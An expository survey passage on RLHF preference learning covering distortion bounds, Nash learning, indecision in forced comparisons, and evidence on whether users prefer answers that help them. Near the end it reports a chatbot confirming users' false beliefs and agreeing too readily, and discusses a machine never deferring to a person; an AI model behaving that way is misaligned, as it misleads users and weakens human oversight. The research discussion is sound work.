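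Win rates don't always show which answer is better on average, because the logistic curve flattens out. A welfare gain of 1 from answer A raises one person's chance of picking it from 50% to 99%, or by 49 percentage points. If ten people each gain 0.1 instead, their chances rise by about 11.3 points each, or 113 in total. The total welfare gain is the same, but the ten people have more than twice the influence on the win rate. If the curve were a straight line, each person's influence would be proportional to their gain, and win rates would show which answer is better on average. Halpern and colleagues note that with any other curve, two populations can produce identical win rates and still differ in average welfare.

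### How large the loss can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, turn this into bounds on distortion, the same worst-case ratio as before but with utility averaged over many people. They assume unlimited comparisons and the model of choice just described. If each person supplies only one comparison, and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

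$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.34 when $\beta$ is 4.6.

The proof uses a population whose votes contain no information about which answer has the highest average value. Suppose 4.5% of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 95.5% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.02. The minority nearly always votes for the special answer, and the majority votes against it only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so every pair of answers splits 50–50. The special answer has an average value of 0.045 and the others 0.019, a ratio of about 2.3, but a training method can only guess which one is special, and with thousands of possible answers it will almost certainly guess wrong.

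Standard reward learning has a weaker guarantee. Without a drift penalty, it always ends up choosing the Borda winner, and Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is then at most the square of the floor. For large $\beta$, this distortion can be at least about $\beta$, which is twice the floor.

| $\beta$ | Chance of picking the best possible answer over the worst | Floor for any method | Upper bound for standard reward learning without a drift penalty |
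|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The bounds get worse as people become more reliable, for the same reason that a perfectly consistent evaluator's choices don't show how strong a preference is. The bounds also depend on the assumption that people with little at stake choose almost at random. Under that assumption, with $\beta$ at 4.6, someone who gains 0.01 from a shorter answer picks it 51% of the time. But a person with a mild but steady preference for short answers would pick it nearly every time, and a population of such people would be closer to the bottom row of the table, or below it.

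The drift penalty can make things far worse. Here is a version of the paper's example with $\beta$ at 10:

- One person in 1,000 values B at 1 and the other two answers at 0. Everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0.
- Nearly all the comparisons in the data are against C, which appears, say, 2,000 times as often as A or B. C wins almost every time, but its few losses matter. B beats it in 0.10% of contests, thanks to the one person in 1,000, and A in only 0.06%.
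- The reward model therefore scores B above A, even though 73% of people would pick A over B if asked directly. Annotators see that pair too rarely for it to affect the fit.
- The starting model hardly ever writes C, and the limit on drift prevents training from making C common. The only real choice is between A and B, and the model learns to write B.

A has an average value of 0.1 and B of 0.001, so the trained model is about 100 times worse than it could have been. In general, this loss can grow exponentially with $\beta$. Gölz and colleagues show that it can be arbitrarily large for any $\beta$ if the two answers in each pair aren't drawn independently. They point out that Chatbot Arena's leaderboard comes from the same kind of fit, and that the site deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

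The example needs a large mismatch between the answers that people compared and the answers that the starting model writes. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) proved that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. It studies a version of RLHF that caps the reward scores. In a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion of this version is roughly $\beta B$, where $B$ bounds the logarithm of the mismatch, so a thousandfold mismatch raises $B$ to only about 7. If there is no mismatch, the distortion is proportional to $\beta$, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. Developers can keep the mismatch small by having people compare answers from the model they are about to train, instead of reusing an old dataset of other models' answers.

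### Nash learning from human feedback

Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the floor exactly, regardless of which pairs of answers people compared. In this method, a model plays a game against a rival model. Both answer the same prompt, and each model's payoff is the share of people who prefer its answer minus the share who prefer the rival's. Training looks for an equilibrium of this game, in practice by having the model compete with versions of itself. The method uses predictions of how people would compare two answers instead of scores for individual answers.

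To prove that this reaches the floor, let $U(\pi)$ be the average utility of a model $\pi$, let $\pi_N$ be the equilibrium model, and let $\pi^*$ be the model with the highest average utility that the limit on drift allows.

1. The game is symmetric, so the equilibrium model gets at least half the votes against any permitted rival. That includes $\pi^*$, although nobody knows which model $\pi^*$ is.
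2. The logistic curve can be bounded by straight lines, and straight lines can be averaged over people. This shows that the equilibrium model's share of the votes against $\pi^*$ exceeds one half by at most $\beta\big(\tfrac14 U(\pi_N) - \ell\, U(\pi^*)\big)$, where $\ell = (\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12)/\beta$.
3. By the first step, this quantity can't be negative. So $U(\pi^*)/U(\pi_N)$ is at most $1/(4\ell)$, which is the floor.

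Standard reward learning compares the Borda winner with the best answer only indirectly, through how each does against random alternatives. The proof for standard reward learning has to use the straight lines twice, which produces the square.

Nash learning would always give answer A in the example with 100 annotators, because A beats both of the others. When no answer beats all the others, it chooses among several at random. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so Nash learning gives each answer a third of the time.

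The method with the best worst case is not always the best choice. Suppose the 55 annotators who put A first value it at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other 45 value B at 1 and A at 0. If they all vote consistently, Nash learning picks A, with an average value of 0.55, and standard reward learning picks B, with an average of 0.945. With other values, A would have the higher average. Choosing between the two methods therefore means guessing which kind of disagreement is more common, because we can't determine that from the comparisons.

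### What a second answer from the same person adds

Average welfare also ignores how the benefits are spread. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about inequality would prefer the first. Training an AI to take inequality into account requires knowing how much an answer's value differs from person to person, but a 50–50 vote could mean either that everyone is nearly indifferent or that half the people love an answer and the other half hate it.

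In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) work out how many comparisons each person has to make. In their model, an answer is a list of $d$ features, and each person has a list of weights $\theta$, one per feature. A person values an answer by the weighted sum of its features. A comparison between two answers whose features differ by $q$ shows only whether $\theta \cdot q$ is positive. They assume that the developer can ask about differences in any direction and that each person's $\theta$ is a vector of length 1.

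Under these conditions, one comparison per person is enough to maximise average welfare. For one person, the directions $q$ that they say yes to fill the half of space centred on $\theta$, so the average of those directions points along $\theta$. Averages add up across people, so it doesn't matter that each question goes to someone new. If $Q(q)$ is the share of people who say yes to $q$, the average weights are

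$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{c_d}\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[Q(q)\,q\big]$$

where $c_d$ is a known constant and $q$ is a random direction.

This is compatible with the 60–40 example because other trade-offs can reveal how much brevity matters. Suppose A is one unit briefer than B and otherwise identical, and that everyone also cares about politeness. In the first population, A's supporters put a weight of 0.1 on brevity and 0.995 on politeness, and its opponents put −0.9 and 0.44. In the second, supporters put 0.5 on brevity, opponents put −0.5, and both put 0.87 on politeness. Both populations split 60–40 over A and B. But if other people from each population were asked whether they would accept an answer that is one unit briefer and half a unit less polite, nobody in the first would accept it, while 60% of the second would.

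The result depends on the assumption that everyone's weights have the same overall length, meaning that everyone cares the same amount in total. Someone with ten times as much at stake in everything would still make the same choices, so the comparison of how much different people care comes from the assumption, not the data. We may well want to make this assumption anyway, as "one person, one vote" does, but it would give no extra weight to the annotator with diabetes in the grocery example.

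Even with all these assumptions, we can't be certain of anything about how preferences vary across people if each person makes only one comparison. For example, in one population, half the people might want polite answers, half blunt ones, and nobody cares much about length. In another, half might want brief answers, half long ones, and nobody cares much about politeness. Any single question can split both populations 50–50, but a very polite answer would please half of the first population, annoy the other half, and hardly affect the second population.

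Asking each person two questions can reveal the difference between the populations. In the first question, one answer is more polite and slightly briefer than the other. In the second, one is more polite and slightly longer. People in the first population pick the more polite answer both times or neither time, while people in the second pick it exactly once. Each question still splits 50–50 in both populations, so the difference shows only when each person's two answers are kept together.

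Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person determine the entire distribution of weights, and so every objective that depends on it, including those that penalise inequality. One comparison per person determines the features of the distribution that change sign when everyone's weights are reversed, such as the average. The features that don't change sign, such as the spread, can be built from products of two that do, and a pair of answers from one person measures such a product. One question per person can also determine the whole distribution if people say yes only when they prefer an answer by more than some threshold, and this holds for almost any choice of threshold.

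These results show what is possible with very large samples. The formula for the spread multiplies each pair of answers by $1/c_d^2$, which is roughly $2\pi d$. For a language model that represents text with 4,096 numbers, this factor is about 26,000, and sampling error grows with it, so a developer would have to use far fewer features. The assumption that values are weighted sums of known features may also fail. Yet the basic requirement, two linked answers per person, is easy to meet. Most annotators already make many comparisons. Ge and colleagues note that datasets typically omit the identifiers that would show which comparisons came from the same person, but developers could fix this by including an anonymous number for each annotator.

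Questions with three options can supply a similar link. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) assume that people's values for a fixed list of answers follow a normal distribution, in which liking one answer can go with liking another. They prove that comparisons of pairs always leave infinitely many such distributions possible. Suppose the options for a wedding toast are two similar jokes and a sincere tribute, and every pair splits people 50–50. This could happen because tastes for the three are unrelated, or because half the people like both jokes and the other half like neither. If people are asked to pick the best of all three, they choose the tribute a third of the time in the first case and about half the time in the second.

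Picking the tribute out of three means preferring it to the first joke and also to the second, so one click records two comparisons by the same person. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices determine the whole distribution, apart from an overall scale and a shift that no choice could reveal. Knowing which tastes go together lets a developer predict what someone who liked one joke will think of the next, and the method improved such predictions on several real datasets. However, it is designed for a fixed list of items, which open-ended text doesn't have, and the number of groups of three it must examine grows roughly with the square of the list's length. Still, a ranking of four to nine answers, like those the InstructGPT contractors produced, contains many best-of-three choices, and splitting it into separate pairs loses the links between one person's comparisons.

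*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that a 50–50 split could come from people who have no clear preference but have to pick something, rather than from differences between people.

### Why pooled comparisons may work anyway

Reward models trained on pooled comparisons have produced very popular chatbots despite this problem, and Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They agree that Bradley–Terry learning can fail to rank an answer first when majorities prefer it to each of its rivals, as happened to A. But they prove that this failure cannot occur when exactly one annotator judges each pair, which they say is usual because a second opinion doubles the cost. Every contest is then 1–0 instead of 55–45. An answer that wins all its contests has the highest possible Borda score, so it comes first.

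The theorem is correct, but each majority in it is one person's choice. If a different random annotator judges each pair in the earlier example, A wins both of its contests only 30% of the time ($0.55 \times 0.55$). B wins both of its contests 45% of the time, and in the remaining 25% the results form a circle, with no winner. So the method finds the winner in the data when there is one, but the data usually don't have the same winner as the population. If one annotator judges all three pairs, as the InstructGPT contractors did when they ranked answers, the method recovers that person's ranking without pooling anyone else's.

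The theorem also lets each answer's score vary independently, whereas a real reward model learns from many similar prompts at once. If 55% of annotators prefer one style of answer across thousands of prompts, the training data are much closer to a 55–45 split than to a 1–0 result, and the model's ranking again follows the Borda count. Datasets such as MultiPref, which have several annotators per pair, directly violate the assumption of one judgment per pair. Xiao and colleagues themselves call the good behaviour "largely incidental", a by-product of saving money.

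For data with several opinions per pair, they recommend taking a majority vote first and training on the result as a single comparison. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems already do this, treating the minority votes as noise. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first, as the majority wanted. But a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split now produce the same record. Majority labels therefore discard the share of votes, which was at least some evidence about welfare in the 60–40 case with inconsistent choosers.

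A better defence is that people often agree, or disagree only about things that matter little to any of them. On such prompts, the Borda winner, the majority winner and the answer with the highest average value will often be the same. Oko and colleagues' bounds also suggest that standard training does reasonably well on average when the compared answers come from the right model. Gölz and colleagues call a distortion of 2.34 "quite reasonable" for a worst case, and ordinary disagreements should cause less distortion than populations designed to defeat the method.

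The evidence of success is weaker than it looks, however, because most of it also consists of pooled comparisons. For example, the InstructGPT team showed that contractors preferred the new model's answers. In the 60–40 example with consistent choosers, a model that switched from B to A would win 60% of such tests whether it raised average welfare by 0.10 or lowered it by 0.30. To distinguish these cases, a test would have to measure how much individual people gained or lost.

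## What can a forced choice between two answers not express?

Even if a developer trains on only one person's comparisons, so that no opinion gets lost in pooling, forced choices leave out two kinds of information. The person may care how a model behaves across many prompts, which a single pair of answers doesn't show. They may also have no settled view about a pair and pick an answer only because they have to.

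Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study both problems with a model of one person who holds several values at once. A decision rule $F$ assigns an output to every possible input, such as a chatbot's reply to every prompt. A priority is a ranking of whole rules by one standard. For example, if a runaway trolley has to hit one of two groups, someone might want the rule to save as many people as possible, to save their own family, and to avoid putting most of the harm on one ethnic group. Each priority $j$ has a utility function $u_j(F)$ and a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

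Annotators don't compare whole rules, only two answers, $y$ and $y'$, to one prompt $x$. To work out which answer a priority favours, take some rule $F$, change only its reply to this prompt, and compare the results:

$$\Delta_j^F = u_j(F_{x \to y}) - u_j(F_{x \to y'})$$

For the priority of saving the most people, this gap is the same whatever $F$ does in other cases. Flanigan and Si call such a priority perfectly separable. For a priority about how harm is spread, the gap depends on who gets hurt in those other cases, which the annotator usually doesn't know.

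The Bradley–Terry model and its relatives are a special case. Flanigan and Si prove that these models match people whose priorities are all perfectly separable and who always lean towards one answer, however weak or mixed the evidence. The usual method works for such people, and the rule with the highest total score also best serves their weighted priorities.

### Acceptable answers, unacceptable pattern

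Suppose a model gets two requests, one for a story about a surgeon and one for a story about a judge. An annotator strongly wants the model to write about both men and women (a weight of 0.9) and slightly prefers stories about men (0.1).

| Surgeon | Judge | Variety | Taste | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Man | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Man | Woman | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Woman | Man | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
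| Woman | Woman | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The annotator now compares two surgeon stories. If the judge is a man, variety favours the woman surgeon by 1 point. If the judge is a woman, it favours the man by 1 point. The annotator doesn't know which is true, so these considerations cancel out and only the slight taste is left. The annotator picks the man, and does the same for the judge. A learner with unlimited comparisons would conclude that this person wants men in both stories, which is worth 0.1 to them when 0.95 was available. Neither story has anything wrong with it. (In Flanigan and Si's version, an egalitarian who slightly favours a relative divides two goods between two people.)

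They prove that case-by-case comparisons can't reveal a priority when its evidence cancels out exactly like this for every pair. Removing the priority from the model would change only how noisy the predicted choices look, and the learner has to estimate that noise anyway. The priority's weight could therefore be anything from zero to just under 1, and a better algorithm can't recover the weight from the same kind of question. This can also happen with proportionality and with equal treatment, the demand that a rule treat people alike if they differ only in, say, ethnicity.

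When the evidence cancels only partly, the trace that remains can mislead. To adapt another of their examples, suppose someone wants 60% of a food bank's deliveries to go to district A and 40% to district B, and there are two deliveries. They score each plan by minus the sum of the squared errors in the shares, so splitting the deliveries scores −0.02, sending both to A scores −0.32, and sending both to B scores −0.72. If the other delivery goes to B, sending this one to A gains 0.70. If the other goes to A, sending this one to B gains 0.30. Someone who averages over the two possibilities prefers A by 0.20 for each delivery, so the learned rule sends everything to A, even though splitting the deliveries scores highest.

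The no-trace theorem assumes that the annotator treats every pattern of the model's behaviour elsewhere alike, but real annotators have hunches about that behaviour. An annotator who suspects that the model nearly always writes about men might pick the story about a woman in every pair. The suspicion would then leave a trace in the data, but a standard reward model would fit the choices as a preference for stories about women, and a model trained with it might stop writing about men.

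Language models write partly at random, which reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. If annotators split evenly, both stories get the same reward, and training keeps the starting model's proportions of men and women. But if 55% pick the story about a man, a weak drift penalty ($\beta = 0.1$) would let an evenly balanced starting model end up writing about men 7.4 times as often as women.

Developers who know which pattern worries people can ask about it directly by showing them ten stories from each of two models side by side. For patterns nobody has thought of, Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities in words.

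### Torn or indifferent

Even when every priority is separable, the priorities can disagree. Flanigan and Si therefore add up the weighted evidence for each answer separately. Call the totals $s^+$ and $s^-$. The person is indifferent if there is little evidence either way, and conflicted if there is plenty but it is too evenly divided:

$$\text{indifferent if } s^+ + s^- < \tau_r, \qquad \text{conflicted if } |s^+ - s^-| < \tau_\kappa\,(s^+ + s^-)$$

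The second condition applies only if the first doesn't. In all other cases the person has a definite preference.

Suppose a writer asks a chatbot for its opinion of a weak first novel. Answer A is blunt and answer B is gentle but vague. For one annotator, honesty counts 0.5 in favour of A and kindness counts 0.45 in favour of B. A second pair of answers differs only in style, which counts 0.05 in favour of A. A leads by 0.05 in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model gives A the same chance of being chosen in each. But with both thresholds at 0.25, the annotator is torn over the novel and indifferent about the style. A forced choice doesn't show whether the annotator is torn, indifferent or firmly in favour of A.

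The damage from forcing a choice depends on how people choose when they are undecided. Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people who compared candidates for a benefit, each giving different weights to five known features. The learning algorithm assumed the Bradley–Terry model and selected its own questions. It recovered the weights almost perfectly when undecided people chose as that model predicts. When they chose in other ways, the errors in the weights were between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. The table shows how much value the learned rule lost when choosing among five candidates, as a share of the gap between the best and worst choices.

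| What undecided people do | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important priority that settles the matter | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The learned rules usually led to good choices, but occasionally to large mistakes. Favouring people like oneself did the most harm because it shifts the weights in a consistent direction.

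Letting people report indecision removed much of the problem and reduced the number of questions needed. With both thresholds at 0.4, the learner's error in the weights (which can be at most 2) fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and reached 0.014 after 100. With forced answers, the error was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though these simulated people chose exactly as the learner assumed. When the learner discarded the undecided answers, which left a biased sample, the error was 0.34.

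An annotator's indecision helps narrow down how much weight they give each value. Choosing a blunt answer over a kinder one shows only that they weigh honesty above kindness, perhaps by a lot, while being torn shows that the two weights are close. The learner gained hardly more information from separate "torn" and "indifferent" buttons than from a single "can't decide" button.

These simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise. Real annotators might report indecision to avoid thinking, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge, and the gains could be smaller if the learner didn't choose the questions. Also, nobody has a list of five features that covers everything people value in a chatbot's answers.

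### What people do when they can decline to choose

Most of the human evidence comes from imaginary decisions about who should receive a kidney. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked 122 people 15 such questions, describing each patient by age, drinking and number of young dependents. Sixty participants had to choose a patient. The other 62 could flip a coin instead, and did so 30% of the time.

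If people who had to choose guessed at random when they were undecided, we could predict their answers by splitting the coin flips evenly between the two patients. That gives the more popular patient 77% of the votes, while ignoring the coin flips gives 89%. The people who had to choose gave that patient 83%, and the differences from both figures were statistically significant. Forcing an answer therefore did more than add random guesses. It can also change which option leads. McElfresh and colleagues imagine a vote that X wins by 10 to 6 when everyone must choose, but where Y leads by 5 to 4 when seven people can say they are undecided.

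People also had different reasons for flipping. In a second study, the team fitted several models to 106 people who had used the coin at least once. A model in which people flip when the patients seem about equally deserving fitted best for 27% of them. For another 21%, the best was a model in which they flip when both patients seem very deserving. The standard model with no special account of indecision came first for only 5%. (A neural network, which doesn't explain anyone's reasons, was best for 28%.)

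Repeating a question is another way to look for unsettled preferences. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) questioned whether moral choices are stable enough to train on. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Moral Change or Noise?*, where 404 people took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. In each session, they made 60 decisions about which patient should get a kidney, and six of the decisions came up twice. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the decision, and they did so more often when the patients' advantages were more mixed.

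The Bradley–Terry model predicts some reversals on close calls, so they don't prove that anyone felt torn. But people's general approach also seemed to shift. Models fitted to two of a person's sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Models trained on a person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were least stable in both respects than for the 147 who were most stable. Some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, although a developer should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second.

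Interviews come closer to showing when people feel conflicted. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), researchers asked 20 people to talk through three decisions each about who should get a kidney. Flanigan and Si searched the transcripts for hedging, changes of mind and discomfort, and found at least one sign of indecision in 18 of them. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The researchers had deliberately picked hard cases, so we can't use this figure to estimate how often annotators feel this way about ordinary chatbot answers.

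### How a rational person comes to look irrational

Economists call a person's preferences complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. If the preferences are incomplete, there are some pairs the person can't rank, even as equal. A small improvement to one option can reveal whether the person finds the two equally good or can't rank them. For example, if an annotator found a blunt answer and a gentle one exactly as good as each other, fixing a typo in the blunt one should make it the better answer. An annotator who is torn between honesty and kindness will probably still be torn after the fix.

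Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show what happens when such a person has to choose. They give the person two utility functions. If one option is better on both, the person prefers it. If each is better on one, the options are incomparable. A person who must choose anyway puts some weight $w$ on the first utility and $1-w$ on the second, but has no fixed weight in mind, so $w$ varies a little from one occasion to the next. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be A's lead on each utility, $t$ the average weight and $\tau$ its standard deviation. The chance of picking A is then approximately

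$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{t\,d_1 + (1-t)\,d_2}{\tau\,|d_1 - d_2|}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose the blunt answer leads by 4 on honesty and trails by 4 on kindness, with $t = 0.55$ and $\tau = 0.1$. The person picks it 69% of the time and reverses the choice on the other occasions. If it instead led by 5 on honesty and by 1 on kindness, they would pick it practically every time. This person is perfectly consistent whenever one answer is better in every way. To a learner that assumes a single utility function, though, the reversals look like mistakes.

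Benavoli and colleagues think forcing a choice could weaken human oversight. In their model, a machine can carry out its own proposal, do nothing, or let the person decide. If the machine is certain it knows the person's utility but expects the person to sometimes pick the worse option, letting the person decide is never its best choice. This argument against letting the person decide no longer applies if the person is rational and can answer "incomparable", and the machine learns both of the person's utilities.

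That guarantee is limited, because when the proposal and the status quo are incomparable, the model allows the machine either to defer to the person or to go ahead. A machine that learns from forced answers may also defer if it is suitably uncertain about what people want. The argument is more convincing as a warning that developers who treat all inconsistency as error will sometimes "correct" people who were torn for good reasons.

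### Asking about one criterion at a time

A developer can ask which answer is more honest and then which is kinder, instead of asking which is better. For the novel, the annotator would pick the blunt answer as more honest and the gentle one as kinder, which would make the conflict clear. For the pair that differs only in style, the annotator would judge the two answers equally honest and equally kind.

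In *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021) use such questions to find compromises that overall comparisons miss. In their opening example, one driving policy is comfortable and another is fast, and 60% of people prefer the comfortable one, but most people like a half-and-half mixture better than either. A method that assumes a mixture's popularity is the average of its parts' popularity cannot predict this. Neither can fixed weights on comfort and speed, because they give the mixture a score between the other two. Bhatia and colleagues instead set a target for the criteria together, such as satisfying at least 40% of people on both comfort and speed, and look for the policy that comes closest to it against any rival.

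They tested the idea with five simulated driving policies. Fifty people compared every pair overall and on five criteria, including speed, predictability and risk of collision. One policy won overall and under all nine sets of weights the team tried. The team then built two mixtures from two targets chosen in advance and showed them to 41 people. One mixture beat the overall winner with 66% of the votes, while the other lost with 29%. The win had a p-value of 0.03, which is weak evidence given that the team had two attempts. The result also depended on the targets, which the researchers chose themselves. Because the data pooled many people, the criteria may have separated groups of people with different tastes as well as different values within one person.

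Comparing two answers on each criterion separately shows which one annotators think is better on each, but not how much kindness is worth giving up for more honesty. To learn that, a developer still needs annotators' overall choices, their ratings of how strongly they prefer one answer, or a decision about what the AI should aim for. Separate criteria also can't reveal a concern about patterns if each question is about a single case. An annotator couldn't say which of two surgeon stories is "more varied", because variety is a property of a set of stories.

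### The system still has to answer

A defender of forced comparisons can reply that the AI will face a forced choice too, because the novelist expects a response and declining to comment would also be one. If the annotator would pick the blunt answer when pressed, perhaps that is what the developer needs to know.

This reply works when there are only two possible actions, nobody else has a stake, and the developer learns nothing from the case about other cases. An undecided annotator gives no reason to prefer either action, so the system might as well take one of them. But there are usually more than two options. For example, a chatbot could ask the novelist whether they want frank criticism or encouragement. Asking is worthwhile if people are torn between the answers, but a nuisance if they merely don't care about the wording. So the distinction between conflict and indifference can greatly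 affect what the AI should do, even though it barely helped the learner in the simulations. Indifference also leaves the developer free to choose the cheaper answer or the one that other people prefer, while conflict doesn't, because something important is at stake either way.

Recording indecision matters most when the same choice recurs. McElfresh and colleagues describe two kidney patients who are alike except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who must choose overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin if they can. A rule that maximised a score learned from the forced answers would give the kidney to the lighter drinker every time, whereas a lottery based on the coin flips would give the heavier drinkers about 500 kidneys in a thousand such cases. The lottery is right if people flipped because they thought one extra drink a week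 was too trivial to decide who gets a kidney. If they flipped to avoid responsibility, as McElfresh and colleagues think some did, they may have wanted somebody else to decide.

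## Do people prefer the answers that leave them better off?

Suppose a developer has solved every problem described so far: the annotator asked the question, reads both answers carefully, reports how strong their preference is, and says when they are undecided. They could still prefer an answer that does them no good. For example, the user who wanted to spend less on groceries might like the advice to skip lunch, follow it, and feel ill by the afternoon.

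Preference data can't show how often people prefer the answers that leave them better off, because that also requires measuring how they fared. Most of the evidence about chatbots dates from 2025 and 2026 and concerns conversations about personal matters. Researchers have used several measures of benefit, including accurate beliefs, willingness to apologise and scores on mental health questionnaires, and people can reasonably disagree about how good these measures are.

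### Ratings of potentially disempowering conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Anthropic's summary gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might mislead them about their suitability for other work, lead them to put a job title ahead of the creative work they really care about, or draft a cover letter that leaves out what drives them, which they then send unchanged.

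A transcript seldom shows what a user's values are or what they did next, so the team measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could have these effects. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each of the three kinds of distortion. If Claude confirms a user's belief in a government plot, the conversation has severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality. If a user regularly asks Claude to rule on right and wrong, including whether they are a good person, the potential for distorting value judgements is moderate.

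Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). When the potential for reality distortion was moderate or severe, it was usually because Claude agreed too readily with what the user already believed, and rarely because it made things up. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle (a chart in Anthropic's summary shows nearer 9.5%), about 5% on health, and under 1% on software.

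The team also examined a separate set of about 564,000 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. For each kind of distortion, the share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential for it.

Conversations were rated well below average when the transcript contained signs that the user's actions or value judgements had actually been distorted. For example, some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". But when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, the ratings stayed above average.

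The low ratings are less informative than they look, because the classifier recognised those cases partly by users saying they regretted taking the advice. A user who has just said that is unlikely to click thumbs up. The high ratings for false beliefs are more worrying, because users who still hold the belief have no reason to complain, just as annotators have no reason to mark down a failed installation if the failure doesn't appear in the log.

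These findings don't show that users approve of an answer because it is disempowering. Someone who wants a theory confirmed may be easier to please than other users. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Timing may explain part of the difference. About 76% of ratings were positive in October 2024 and 84% a year later, and the share of potentially disempowering conversations also rose over that period. These conversations therefore come disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall, but the team compared them with the average for the whole period.

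The labels are also rough. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and a "mild" case labeled "moderate" would fall within that margin. The data come from one company's users, and the user ratings only from those who chose to give them.

User ratings affect an AI's objective only if training uses them, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model of the kind that Anthropic trains to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies, and sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reward model then picked the best of $N$ replies. The share of disempowering replies among its picks would have grown with $N$ if it favoured them, but the share hardly changed. This reward model had apparently not learned the bias that user ratings suggest, but selecting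 replies with it did not make disempowering ones less common either. The AI that labelled the replies was inconsistent, so a small bias could have gone unnoticed.

### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

An experiment can avoid the problem that different people seek out different conversations. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK population by age, gender and race. They talked to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned how strongly each participant's version sought a relationship with them. Warm versions joked, simulated emotion, claimed to have personal experiences and showed interest in the user, while cold ones were formal and impersonal.

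The researchers controlled how relationship-seeking the model was with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to this trait. They added the vector to the activations at one of five strengths, from −1 to +1. They chose this over a written instruction, which would have been easier, because participants' messages could have overridden the instruction. Half the participants discussed personal and emotional topics, and half discussed UK politics. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

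The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. The first five rows use scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference, warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first conversation | +11 points |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth conversation | +4 points |
| How helpful the AI was, whole month | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness at the end of each week's conversations | +6.0 points |
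| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, general wellbeing) | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health (loneliness, social connections) | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

Over time, people came to like the warm versions less and the cold ones more. The warm versions slightly improved people's mood after each conversation, but this benefit also faded. The finding of no effect on emotional health is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations. However, a month of short conversations may be too little to change anyone's mental health.

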